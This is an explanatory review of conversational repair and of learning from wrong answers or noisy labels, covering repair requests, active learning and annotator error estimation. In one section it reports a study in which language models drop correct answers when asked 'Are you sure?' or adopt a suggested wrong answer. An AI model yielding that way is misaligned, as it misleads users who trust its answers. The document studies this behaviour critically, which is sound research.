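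The figure of 1.4 minutes applies to relaxed conversation and may not hold elsewhere. Ngo, Rollet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Visual Features Improve Other-Initiated Repair Detection?*, use recordings of Dutch pairs in which one person described an unfamiliar object and the other had to identify it. Their counts work out to one request every 1.3 minutes in these recordings and one every nine minutes in their recordings of French speakers talking over video.

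### Matching human requests to an agent's questions

A question-asking agent can make a rough equivalent of each kind of request. In the game with 16 numbers, suppose the agent has asked its four questions about halves and blocks, the error rate is 10%, and 15 is the leading candidate.

| Human request | What it asks for | Equivalent in the number game | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Huh?" | The whole answer again | Repeat all four questions | 0.84 bits from four questions |
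| "Who?" | One part again | Repeat the second question | 0.21 bits from one question |
| "You mean Robert?" | Confirmation of a candidate | "Is it 15?" | 0.49 bits from one question |

The most specific request is again the most efficient, because "You mean Robert?" tests everything that led the hearer to think of Robert. Human behaviour fits this too. Offers like this one made up 83% of requests for repair in the Dutch matching task, where both people could see the possible objects, but only 15% in the French conversations, where there was no such list.

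An offer resembles the confirmation questions that de Vries and colleagues suspected people were asking in their picture-guessing game. Testoni and Bernardi (2021) built an artificial questioner for the same game that asks questions to confirm its current guess. Such a question can expose an earlier error only if a wrong guess would probably get a different reply from a correct one.

That condition fails if the answerer agrees too easily. People seem fairly willing to reject an offered interpretation. Schegloff and colleagues found that blunt corrections, with "No" and the right version, often occur because the hearer has just checked their understanding. But suppose an answerer wrongly says "yes" to 30% of questions when the true answer is no, and wrongly says "no" to only 5% when the true answer is yes. A "yes" to "Is it 15?" then multiplies the odds on 15 by 0.95/0.3, or about 3. A "no"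 to "Is it a number other than 15?" multiplies them by 0.7/0.05, or 14. The agent should therefore phrase its check so that a "no" from this answerer supports its guess. The travel assistant could ask "Would a flight after six suit you?" instead of "You want to leave before six, right?"

### Where the comparison fails

People take the other person's effort into account. The agents described so far mostly count questions, so "Please explain all that again" and "Six o'clock?" each count as one. An agent that imitated human repair would also count the length of the reply it asked for. This makes no difference in the number game, because every reply is one word.

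People also notice problems while someone is still speaking. A speaker can abandon a word halfway through, and a hearer can frown before the sentence ends. A text-based agent usually receives a message only after the user has finished and corrected it, so it can't react partway through and misses the hesitation that might have warned a human listener that an answer was uncertain.

*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) reports that people usually abandon a repair after one or two turns. Earlier studies it reviews found that language models ask more clarifying questions than people, and ask increasingly many as a conversation continues. In one of Schegloff and colleagues' examples of human repair, Roger asks Ken what he thinks, Ken says "Hm?", and Roger tells him to forget it. Giving up may be sensible in a chat between friends,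 where little depends on the answer, but a doctor asking about allergies should persist.

People don't always manage to repair misunderstandings either, especially in writing. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (2025) reports that Reddit users often start repairs that nobody completes. Someone who asks "What do you mean?" in an online thread may get no reply, whereas a friend across the table would find it awkward to ignore the question.

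### Asking or thinking harder

A hearer who is unsure what someone meant can sometimes work it out without asking. Suppose a friend points towards two people with glasses, one of whom also wears a hat, and says "the one with glasses". The hearer might reason that the friend would have mentioned the hat if they had meant the person wearing it. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning. It can take a lot of computation, because the hearer has to consider what the speaker would have said for each possible meaning. With 16 meanings and 16 phrases, there are 256 combinations to consider, and more if each person also reasons about the other's reasoning.

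van Arkel, Woensdregt and colleagues (2020), in *A simple repair mechanism can alleviate computational demands of pragmatic reasoning*, compared the two approaches in simulated conversations. Agents that could signal trouble and ask for a repair needed less computation than agents that relied on pragmatic reasoning, but their conversations were longer. The balance depended heavily on exactly how the repair mechanism worked. Another set of simulations, in *The treachery of words*, found that pragmatic reasoning alone already accounted for much of the agents' success, and that repair helped under the right conditions.

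Whether a language-model agent should reason longer or ask a question depends on whose time is scarce. Interrupting a busy user may be worse than using extra computation, so the agent might reason first and ask only if it still can't choose between two readings. But reasoning can't recover information that the user never gave. If a request is equally likely to refer to either of two Roberts, the agent should briefly ask which one the user means.

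### Questioning a language model's answer

Language models also have to respond when someone else starts a repair. Lachenmaier and colleagues tested this with 2,511 solvable mathematics problems and 2,600 unsolvable ones. One unsolvable problem, for instance, involves rows that each contain minus six crayons. Five models answered every problem. The researchers then questioned each answer in three separate ways, whether or not it was right:

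- "Are you sure?"
- "Are you sure that [the model's answer] is correct?"
- "Shouldn't it be 36?"

These become more specific in the same way as "Huh?", "Who?" and "You mean Robert?". The number 36 was plausible in size but was not the right answer to any solvable problem. The models produced 76,665 follow-up replies. An answer to an unsolvable problem counted as right only if the model declined to give a solution.

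| Model | Right at first, solvable | Right at first, unsolvable | Kept a right answer, solvable | Kept a wrong answer, unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 41% | 99% | 73–77% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 45% | 97–99.7% | 77–92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 42% | 98% | 43–48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 95% | 18% | 57–69% | 44–51% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 85% | 40% | 63–92% | about 40%, for the first two follow-ups |

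Across the different follow-ups, GPT-4o and Phi-4 kept nearly all their right answers, but also about three-quarters or more of their wrong ones. DeepSeek's model changed its answers much more often, whether they were right or wrong.

Whether that readiness helps depends on how often the first answer was wrong. When asked "Are you sure?", the DeepSeek model abandoned 43% of its right answers to solvable problems. It also corrected 62% to 70% of its wrong answers to these problems, but it had few to correct. Routinely asking the question would therefore lower its accuracy on them from 95% to about 57%. On unsolvable problems, where most of its first answers were wrong, the same question would raise its accuracy from 18% to between 53% and 59%.

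The size of the fall is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. In an appendix, average accuracy on solvable problems after the follow-ups is 37% for DeepSeek's model and 40% for Mistral's, but the rates at which the models kept correct answers imply about 60% or more for both. Some of the groups were also small. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got only about 50 solvable problems wrong, so its correction rate of 12% to 24% means it corrected about 6 to 12 answers.

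GPT-4o was hardly more likely to answer 36 after a follow-up suggesting that wrong answer than after the other follow-ups. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, answered 36 to 1,127 of the unsolvable problems (43%) after the suggestion, although it kept nearly all its right answers to solvable ones. A suggestion seems to have had the most influence when the problem had no right answer. An agent that suggests a possible answer to a model like this could easily mistake the model's agreement for evidence that the answer is right.

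"Are you sure?" is also ambiguous. It can be a sincere request to check or a polite way of saying "You're wrong", and Schegloff and colleagues note that people often use requests for repair to signal disagreement. In everyday conversation, the question suggests that the other person has noticed something odd. Here it followed every answer, so it was no evidence of an error. The best response would have been to work through the problem again and change the answer only if the new working supported a different one.

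All five models are now old; the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from 2025. Manoranjan and colleagues also found that expressions of doubt often changed the diagnosis in medical conversations. Their study included newer models, but with reasoning modes turned off. Neither study shows how the strongest current models would respond to "Are you sure?" when they can reason before replying.

### Recognising a request for repair

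An agent can respond to a request for repair only if it recognises it. "What do you mean?" is easy to spot in typed text, but in speech the same words can be a request for repair or an ordinary part of the conversation, depending on tone, timing and what came before.

In *Mm, Wat?*, Ngo, Rollet and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect requests for repair, using the words and sound of 19 Dutch pairs doing the object-matching task. It achieved an F-score of 94.6%, but the test was easier than real use in two ways. They balanced the data so that requests for repair were about as common as other speech, and the model could use what people said after the request as well as before it. An agent in a live conversation has to react before it hears what comes next. With only the request and the preceding speech, the model scored 83.5%. Even with the later speech, it missed some short requests,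 such as "Sorry, again?"

The team's 2026 study kept the natural proportion of requests to other speech. The detector based on words and sound then scored 67% on the French recordings and 69% on the Dutch ones. These scores average the results for requests and for other speech, so a detector that never found a request would still score almost 50%. Adding video raised the scores to 71% and 80%. The French gain could be due to chance, because there were only 47 requests and the results varied widely between test sets. The Dutch gain is more convincing. Useful visual signs included frowning and leaning forward in the French recordings, and tilting the head or turning the body in the Dutch ones.

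Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small general-purpose model that can process text, sound and video, scored 35% and 54% without special training. A voice assistant built on such a model would often keep talking when the user hadn't understood the question. The user might then guess an answer, and the assistant would record the guess as a normal reply.

### People correct machines less often

Users may not signal a problem. Corti and Gillespie (2016), in *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, had people talk to Cleverbot, a chatbot, either through a text screen or through a person who spoke its words aloud. Corti, in *Developing the cyranoid method*, calls such a person an echoborg. People were more likely to try to repair misunderstandings when the chatbot appeared to be human than when they knew a machine had produced the words.

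Cleverbot often wrote nonsense, so people may have decided that repair wasn't worth the effort. Users of a capable modern assistant might try harder. But Abbaschian (2026) argues in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* that AI systems that write and summarise messages for people remove opportunities for repair, because a misreading can pass through several exchanges unnoticed. This is a theoretical argument without new measurements.

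If people do correct machines less often, an agent should treat a lack of objections as weaker evidence that it has understood. Suppose the agent restates a user's answer and the user doesn't object. If users object to 80% of misreadings and never to a correct reading, their silence multiplies the odds that the agent was right by 1/0.2, or 5. If they object to only 40% of misreadings, it multiplies the odds by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. An agent that assumed the 80% rate when the true rate was 40% would become too confident each time a restatement drew no objection.

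## Learning from mislabelled training data

Many question-asking agents learn from existing data before they ask any questions. Akinator learns from its past players, and other agents learn which question to ask next from recorded dialogues. The labels in this data can be wrong for the same reasons as any other answer.

A wrong label in the training data, such as "fish" for a whale, can affect every conversation that depends on the trained model, whereas a wrong answer affects only the conversation in which it is given. In active learning, where the learner chooses which examples to have labelled, a wrong label also influences which examples the learner asks about next.

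### What random errors cost

Suppose 70% of patients with a certain symptom have an illness, compared with 30% of patients without the symptom. If 20% of the diagnoses in the training data are wrong at random, 62% of patients with the symptom would be recorded as ill (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), compared with 38% of the others. The errors shrink the gap between the groups from 40 percentage points to 24, or 0.6 times its true size.

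In general, random errors at rate n multiply the gap by 1 − 2n. The chance variation in the data doesn't shrink with it. That variation falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so the learner needs about

1 / (1 − 2n)²

times as many labels to see the gap equally clearly.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Remaining signal | Labels needed, compared with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
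| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |

Mislabelled training data has a similar effect to wrong answers in the number game, where a 20% error rate multiplied the number of questions by 3.6. The effect was larger in the number game because if every answer had been true, there would have been no chance variation.

The table applies to labels with two possible values. With more classes, random errors do less damage because they are spread over many wrong labels. If there are ten classes and 30% of labels are wrong at random, the correct label still appears 70% of the time and each wrong one only 3.3%. This may help explain why deep neural network classifiers are surprisingly resilient to label noise, a finding that *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) calls well documented.

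Systematic errors are different. If every annotator labels whales as fish, collecting more labels only makes the model more certain that whales are fish.

### Why picking informative examples can backfire

Suppose a learner has to sort the numbers from 1 to 16 into "small" and "large", and the large ones start at 11. It only needs to find the boundary, so it can search as the agent in the guessing game did. It asks for the labels of 8 (small), 12 (large), 10 (small) and 11 (large), and can then classify all 16 numbers correctly.

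If the first label is wrong, the learner searches below 8. It gets true labels for 4, 6 and 7, all small, and puts the boundary between 7 and 8. It then misclassifies 8, 9 and 10, even though this boundary fits all the labels it has.

A learner that picks numbers at random gets many labels far from the boundary. These labels do little to locate the boundary, but they can expose an error. If 3 is labelled "large" while 2, 5 and 7 are labelled "small", the label on 3 is probably wrong.

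The examples that would teach a model most are often the ones people find hardest to label. Suppose a fifth of the examples are hard, and people mislabel 30% of those and 5% of the rest. A learner that picks examples at random gets 10% wrong labels, while one that picks hard examples 80% of the time gets 25%.

In *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, Forhad and Shi (2026) found that choosing the most informative examples to train neural networks worked better than choosing at random when every label was right, but worse when a moderate share of the labels were wrong.

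The labelling budget could also explain such a reversal, because a method that doesn't suit the budget can lose to random choice even when there are no label errors. Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025) point out in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* that choosing examples the model is unsure about works best with hundreds of labels per class, while choosing typical examples works better with only a few.

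### Spending part of the budget on second labels

Forhad and Shi set aside a fifth of the labelling budget to ask again about examples that already have a label. Their program chooses these examples using two scores. The first is the example's distance from the model's boundary between classes, because wrongly labelled examples tend to lie close to it. The second measures how much the example's label conflicts with those of similar examples. The program relies mainly on the first score early in training and gradually shifts towards the second. However, when Forhad and Shi tested the scores separately, the second worked better early on and the first worked better later, which is the reverse of that schedule.

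The experiments used four sets of images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10) and medical images (PathMNIST). In the main tests, a simulated annotator gave a random wrong label 30% of the time. The table shows results from late in training on three of the sets.

| Images | Accuracy, second labels at random | Accuracy, second labels for suspects | Wrong labels corrected, random | Wrong labels corrected, suspects |
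|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88% | 95% | 11% | 39% |
| FashionMNIST | 69% | 74% | 10% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43% | 47% | 12% | 17% |

Choosing suspects was better on all three sets, but even on MNIST it left 61% of the wrong labels uncorrected. The model still reached 95% accuracy there, which fits the idea that random errors spread over ten classes do limited harm. The methods for choosing examples for a second label performed almost equally well on MNIST at an error rate of 10%, but Forhad and Shi's method was clearly ahead at 50%.

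Forhad and Shi also tested a more realistic kind of error on the digits, in which the annotator confuses similar shapes such as 7 and 1. After 50 rounds of labelling, accuracy was 70.1% without second labels, 74.2% with second labels for randomly chosen examples and 84.9% with their method. An earlier method, ActiveLab, reached 83.7% and had been ahead at rounds 25 and 35. Asking again about suspicious labels therefore helped considerably, but this test gives little reason to prefer Forhad and Shi's way of finding them to ActiveLab's.

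### Is asking one person again as good as asking several?

Forhad and Shi argue that it is. They reason that one annotator with a 20% error rate is equivalent to two imaginary annotators who each supply half the labels, one with a 10% error rate and the other with 30%. The average error rate is the same either way.

That is true of a single label. But the value of a second label depends on whether it repeats the first one's mistake.

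| Who gives the two labels | Chance that both are wrong, at a 20% error rate |
|---|---|
| One person, with independent errors | 4% |
| Two people, with independent errors | 4% |
| One person, with persistent errors | 20% |
| Two people who share the same false belief | 20% |

The argument therefore requires independent errors, and even then it is only approximately right if annotators differ in skill. If half of them have a 10% error rate and half have 30%, two labels from the same randomly chosen annotator are both wrong 5% of the time, compared with 4% when the designer picks an annotator at random for each label.

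Forhad and Shi acknowledge that real errors may be correlated and describe their model, which assumes independent errors, as a first approximation. Their experiments do not test this assumption, because the simulated annotator must have made its errors independently for second labels to correct them. A person who misreads a smudged 7 as a 1 may well do so again when asked for a second label.

The effect of relabelling also depends on what happens to the old label. If the new label replaces it, and the annotator has an independent 30% error rate, about 30 of every 100 relabelled examples will be wrong afterwards. This is an improvement if 60 were wrong before. But if the program chose the examples at random, about 30 were wrong already, so the second labels would introduce as many errors as they corrected. The gain from random relabelling in the digit test is therefore hard to explain if the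 program replaced the old labels. The correction rates in the earlier table don't settle this, because they count wrong labels that became right but not right labels that became wrong.

### Asking about a similar example instead

Shafir and colleagues assume that an annotator who has mislabelled an example will probably mislabel it again. Their method, Noise-Aware Active Sampling (NAS), therefore asks about a similar example instead of asking about the suspicious one again.

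NAS works with methods that try to cover the whole range of examples using few labels. One of these, ProbCover, represents each picture as a point, with similar pictures close together. A labelled picture covers all the points within a certain distance. ProbCover repeatedly chooses the picture that would cover the most points not yet covered. The weakness is that a wrongly labelled picture also counts as covering its neighbours, so the program may not return to that area. NAS changes the procedure as follows:

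1. A filter divides the labelled pictures into trusted and suspicious ones.
2. Only the trusted pictures count as covering their neighbours, so the area around a suspicious one stays open.
3. The program chooses the next batch from the areas that remain uncovered. It never chooses the same picture twice.
4. The annotator labels the batch, and the process repeats until the budget runs out.

The filter has to work with very few labels. One version trains three simple classifiers on different parts of the labelled data and flags any label that fewer than half of them agree with. Another uses the fact that neural networks usually learn correct labels sooner than wrong ones. It gives a random group of unlabelled pictures a made-up label and measures how readily a simple model learns it. It then flags any label in the original labelled data that the model learns no more readily than most of the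 made-up ones. This second filter worked reasonably well with as few as two correct labels per class.

Shafir and colleagues tested NAS on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of pictures, and on 50 classes from the larger ImageNet collection, with random errors in up to 80% of the labels. Getting an average of four correct labels per class on CIFAR-100 takes 800 labels when half are wrong and 2,000 when 80% are wrong. NAS generally produced a more accurate final model than ProbCover, even when both used the same filter to remove suspicious labels before training.

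Returning to uncovered areas also helped when the researchers replaced the filter with a perfect one, which shows that it is useful in itself. The advantage narrowed when both methods trained on the same number of pictures, so part of it came from better judging how many labels to discard.

The filter can also fail. At very high error rates, it sometimes flagged nearly every label as suspect, so the researchers had the program treat a random share of the flagged labels as trusted. On Clothing1M, a collection of pictures from shopping websites, the filter estimated the share of wrong labels incorrectly, and the researchers had to supply the known rate of 38%. The final model also did better on Clothing1M when it trained on every label, including the flagged ones.

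### When errors cluster on hard examples

Returning to an area is wasteful if most labels there are wrong. The program could use much of its budget on blurred or ambiguous pictures while looking for one with a reliable label. To limit this, a variant of NAS gives less weight to the neighbours of suspicious pictures. If the filter flags 40% of all labels as suspicious, those neighbours count for 0.6 instead of 1 when the program chooses where to look next.

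Shafir and colleagues used CIFAR-100N to test whether real labelling errors cluster. In this dataset, people labelled the CIFAR-100 pictures and got 40.2% of them wrong. A program predicted whether each label was right based on the 20 most similar pictures. It was correct about 65% of the time, which the researchers compare with the 50% expected if errors had no pattern. However, always predicting "right" would score 59.8%, so the evidence of clustering is weaker than that comparison suggests. The weighted variant generally did slightly better than both ProbCover and ordinary NAS on these pictures.

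Asking about a similar example also fails if the annotator is mistaken about the whole class. Someone who thinks whales are fish will mislabel the next whale too. NAS suits errors specific to one picture, such as those caused by a bad camera angle, but correcting a mistaken belief about a whole class requires a different annotator.

### A second label or a new example

If errors are independent, a majority vote among three labels, each with a 20% chance of being wrong, is wrong with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%. This nearly halves the error rate but triples the number of labels per example. An agent that requests the third label only when the first two disagree, which happens 32% of the time, gets the same error rate with an average of 2.32 labels per example.

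We can compare these plans using the earlier formula. Each example is worth about (1 − 2n)² of a correctly labelled one.

| How to spend 300 labels | Examples labelled | Error rate | Equivalent number of correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per example | 300 | 20% | 108 |
| Two labels, and a third if they disagree | 129 | 10.4% | 81 |
| Three labels per example | 100 | 10.4% | 63 |

If examples are free to obtain, labelling new ones is better than getting more labels for the same ones. Photographs are nearly free, since a designer usually has many more than anyone will label. But a medical scan might cost far more than a doctor's opinion of it. At a 20% error rate, getting two or three labels per example becomes better once obtaining an example costs more than about 0.8 times as much as labelling it.

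The comparison also assumes that all examples are equally useful and all labels equally likely to be wrong. The first assumption fails in active learning, because a single label near the decision boundary can determine how the learner classifies many other examples. The second fails when a good filter identifies labels that are much more likely than average to be wrong. In either case, relabelling a few well-chosen examples can help more than labelling the same number of new ones, provided the annotator doesn't repeat the mistake.

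### Estimating annotators' error rates without known answers

A majority vote treats every annotator as equally reliable, so two careless annotators can outvote a careful one. The designer can give the careful one more weight only if the annotators' error rates are known. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the rates and the true labels together:

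1. Start with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these guesses to estimate how often that person is wrong.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible true label, giving more weight to the more reliable annotators.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

The full method estimates a separate error rate for each kind of mistake. An annotator may often call whales fish, for example, but rarely call fish whales.

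It may seem impossible to learn who is right without any known answers, but patterns of agreement contain enough information. For yes/no labels with independent errors that are equally likely in both directions, the share of examples on which two annotators agree, minus the share on which they disagree, equals

(1 − 2 × the first person's error rate) × (1 − 2 × the second person's error rate).

Suppose annotator A has a 5% error rate, while B and C each have 30%. One minus twice the error rate is 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B and C, so the result is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for A and B, 0.36 for A and C, and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for B and C. A designer who sees only these three results can calculate 0.36 × 0.36 / 0.16 = 0.81 and take the square root to get 0.9, which corresponds to A's error rate of 5%. This extends the method of asking one person twice to annotators with different error rates.

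The calculation requires annotators to make their errors independently. Suppose B and C learned from the same faulty guidebook and always give the same label, but are still wrong 30% of the time. The figure for B and C rises from 0.16 to 1. The calculation then gives A an error rate of 32% and B and C an error rate of zero, even though A is the most reliable annotator. Including some examples with known labels would reveal the problem.

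### Training a questioner on imperfect dialogues

If a questioner learns by imitating training dialogues that contain only true answers and correct conclusions, it has no examples of what to do after a mistake.

Testoni and Bernardi (2021), in *Overprotective Training Environments Fall Short at Testing Time*, examined this in the picture-guessing game *GuessWhat?!* An artificial questioner normally learned only from dialogues in which human players had found the right object. During testing, however, it played with an artificial answerer that sometimes gave wrong answers, and it had to continue from its own questions, which were often repetitive.

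To make training more like testing, Testoni and Bernardi had the artificial players play games together using the training pictures. They then replaced a quarter or half of the human dialogues with these games and trained a new questioner on the mixture.

| Training dialogues | Correct object | Games with a repeated question |
|---|---|---|
| All human | 46.3% | 36.8% |
| 25% machine-made | 47.9% | 24.0% |
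| 50% machine-made | 48.1% | 22.5% |

The machine-made dialogues in this table each had five questions. Training on a mixture of human and machine-made dialogues raised accuracy slightly and reduced repetition much more, but accuracy dropped sharply when the questioner trained only on machine-made dialogues. The machine-made dialogues used fewer than 3,000 different words, compared with more than 10,000 in the human dialogues.

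A later version of the work, *Garbage In, Flowers Out* (Testoni and Bernardi, 2022), added a test in which people read dialogues from a questioner trained on the mixture and tried to identify the object. They succeeded, and they felt significantly more confident than people who read dialogues from the original training method. This suggests that the questions remained meaningful to humans.

Neither experiment shows that the questioner learned to recover from wrong answers. The 2021 results do not separate games with wrong answers from the rest, and fewer repeated questions could account for the small gain in accuracy. The machine-made dialogues also come from an ordinary questioner, which may have carried on after a wrong answer as if the answer were true. The part of the program that makes the final guess had a better chance to learn from these faulty dialogues, because its training paired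 them with the correct object.

### Training with an imperfect model of the answerer

A questioner can also be taught how its answerer tends to reply. In *Answerer in Questioner's Mind*, Lee, Heo and Zhang (2018) gave the questioner a neural network that predicts the answer to each question for each candidate. A program used these predictions to calculate information gain and update its belief.

The first test used 10,000 images, each containing 16 small digits in various colours and styles. The questioner asked, for example, how many digits were red. When the answerer recognised every property correctly, the questioner almost always found the right image within six questions. Its success rate fell to 51% when recognition was 95% accurate on average, and to 39% when recognition was 90% accurate.

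At 95% accuracy, the chance of recognising the colour of all 16 digits correctly is only 0.95¹⁶, or 44%, so many of the counts were probably wrong. The experiment tested performance with wrong answers at controlled rates, but it used a fixed number of questions and did not examine what happened after a particular error, so it doesn't show how often the questioner recovered.

In *GuessWhat?!*, success depended on how well the questioner's model matched the answerer. After ten questions, the method found the object in 82.0% of games when the questioner used an exact copy of the answerer, and in 78.7% when it used a model trained on the answerer's replies. Errors that the questioner can predict do little harm because it can allow for them when it updates its belief about which object is the target.

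Chang and Peng (2019), in *Learning Goal-Oriented Visual Dialog Agents*, trained a neural network to imitate a program of this kind and then improved it with reinforcement learning that rewarded each correct final guess. Their artificial answerer answered 21% of test questions incorrectly. The table shows accuracy after ten questions when the questioner had an exact copy of the answerer and when it had a separately trained model.

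| Questioner | Exact copy | Separate model | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that calculates information gain | 82.2% | 71.4% | 10.8 |
| Trained network | 82.5% | 76.3% | 6.1 |

The trained network eventually performed better under a mismatch. With the separate model, it was behind for the first five questions (54.3% against 63.9% after three) and ahead from the sixth.

In one game, the original program asked "Boy on left?" six times in ten questions, got "yes" each time and guessed the wrong object. Its formula treated each reply as independent of the earlier ones, so it kept rating the same question as informative. The trained network asked about several other positions and found the object. This is only one selected game, but the repetition resembles that which wasted turns in the film-recommendation experiments by Li and colleagues.

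Chang and Peng measured the effect of misunderstanding the answerer in general, not recovery from individual wrong answers. The answerer was also a machine in both training and testing. Lee and colleagues warn that a questioner trained by playing with another program will not suit human users unless that program behaves as much like a person as possible.

### Learning from a teacher that never makes a mistake

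Li and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training without errors leaves an agent unable to recover from them. In addition to their circuit and film tasks, they taught a small language model to play a word-guessing game. The secret word is one of 40 five-letter words, and after each guess the player learns which letters are correct, misplaced or absent. The model learned from a Bayesian program that always accurately tracked the remaining words, and the feedback was always true.

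The student learned to check each word against the feedback and list those that remained. This reduced the average number of guesses from 32.0 to 3.4, compared with 2.3 for the teacher. But the student failed to find the word in 9 of 400 games. In 7 of these, it mistakenly left out the secret word while checking or copying the list, then repeated the same wrong guess until it ran out of turns.

The researchers trained three versions of the student, each on a different teacher's games. Together, they dropped the secret word from the list in 15 test games. The word returned in only one of these games, and the student won only three. The teachers' lists had always been right, so the training data contained no example of putting a word back. Li and colleagues also note that the written list includes no measure of confidence, so the student has no sign that something has gone wrong.

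These errors came from the student's own bookkeeping, not from the answerer, so the experiment doesn't measure recovery from wrong answers either. The student had an easier problem than an agent that receives a false answer, because the conversation still contained everything the student needed to correct the list.

The experiments also show that a student can copy a teacher's weaknesses along with its strengths. Li and colleagues used a much larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, as the teacher for the circuit task. Its student asked perfectly formed questions but solved none of the 300 test puzzles, while a student that learned from the Bayesian program's questions and decisions solved 92%. Yet the first student had been better at predicting its teacher's next words on held-out examples, which showed only that its teacher was easy to imitate.

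### How a questioner could practise recovery

A student that sees only its teacher's games can drift into situations the teacher never encountered, and its mistakes then build on each other. Chang and Peng describe a method called DAgger that addresses this part of the problem. The student plays some of the moves itself during training, and the teacher supplies the best next question at every point, including after the student's bad moves, so the student learns how to continue from there.

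The same idea could apply to the word game. The program could start some training games with the secret word missing from the student's list, and have the teacher demonstrate how to recheck the old feedback and restore the word. The methods for reducing contextual inertia also use conversations in which the model has gone wrong.

Wrong answers require a further change, because a teacher that trusts every reply would show the student the wrong way to respond to a false one. In the word game, Li and colleagues' teacher assumed an error rate of only one in a million. A teacher that made soft updates with a realistic error rate could demonstrate a better response if the simulated answerer sometimes gave false replies. The training would need persistent errors as well as random ones, or the student might learn that repeating a question always corrects an error.
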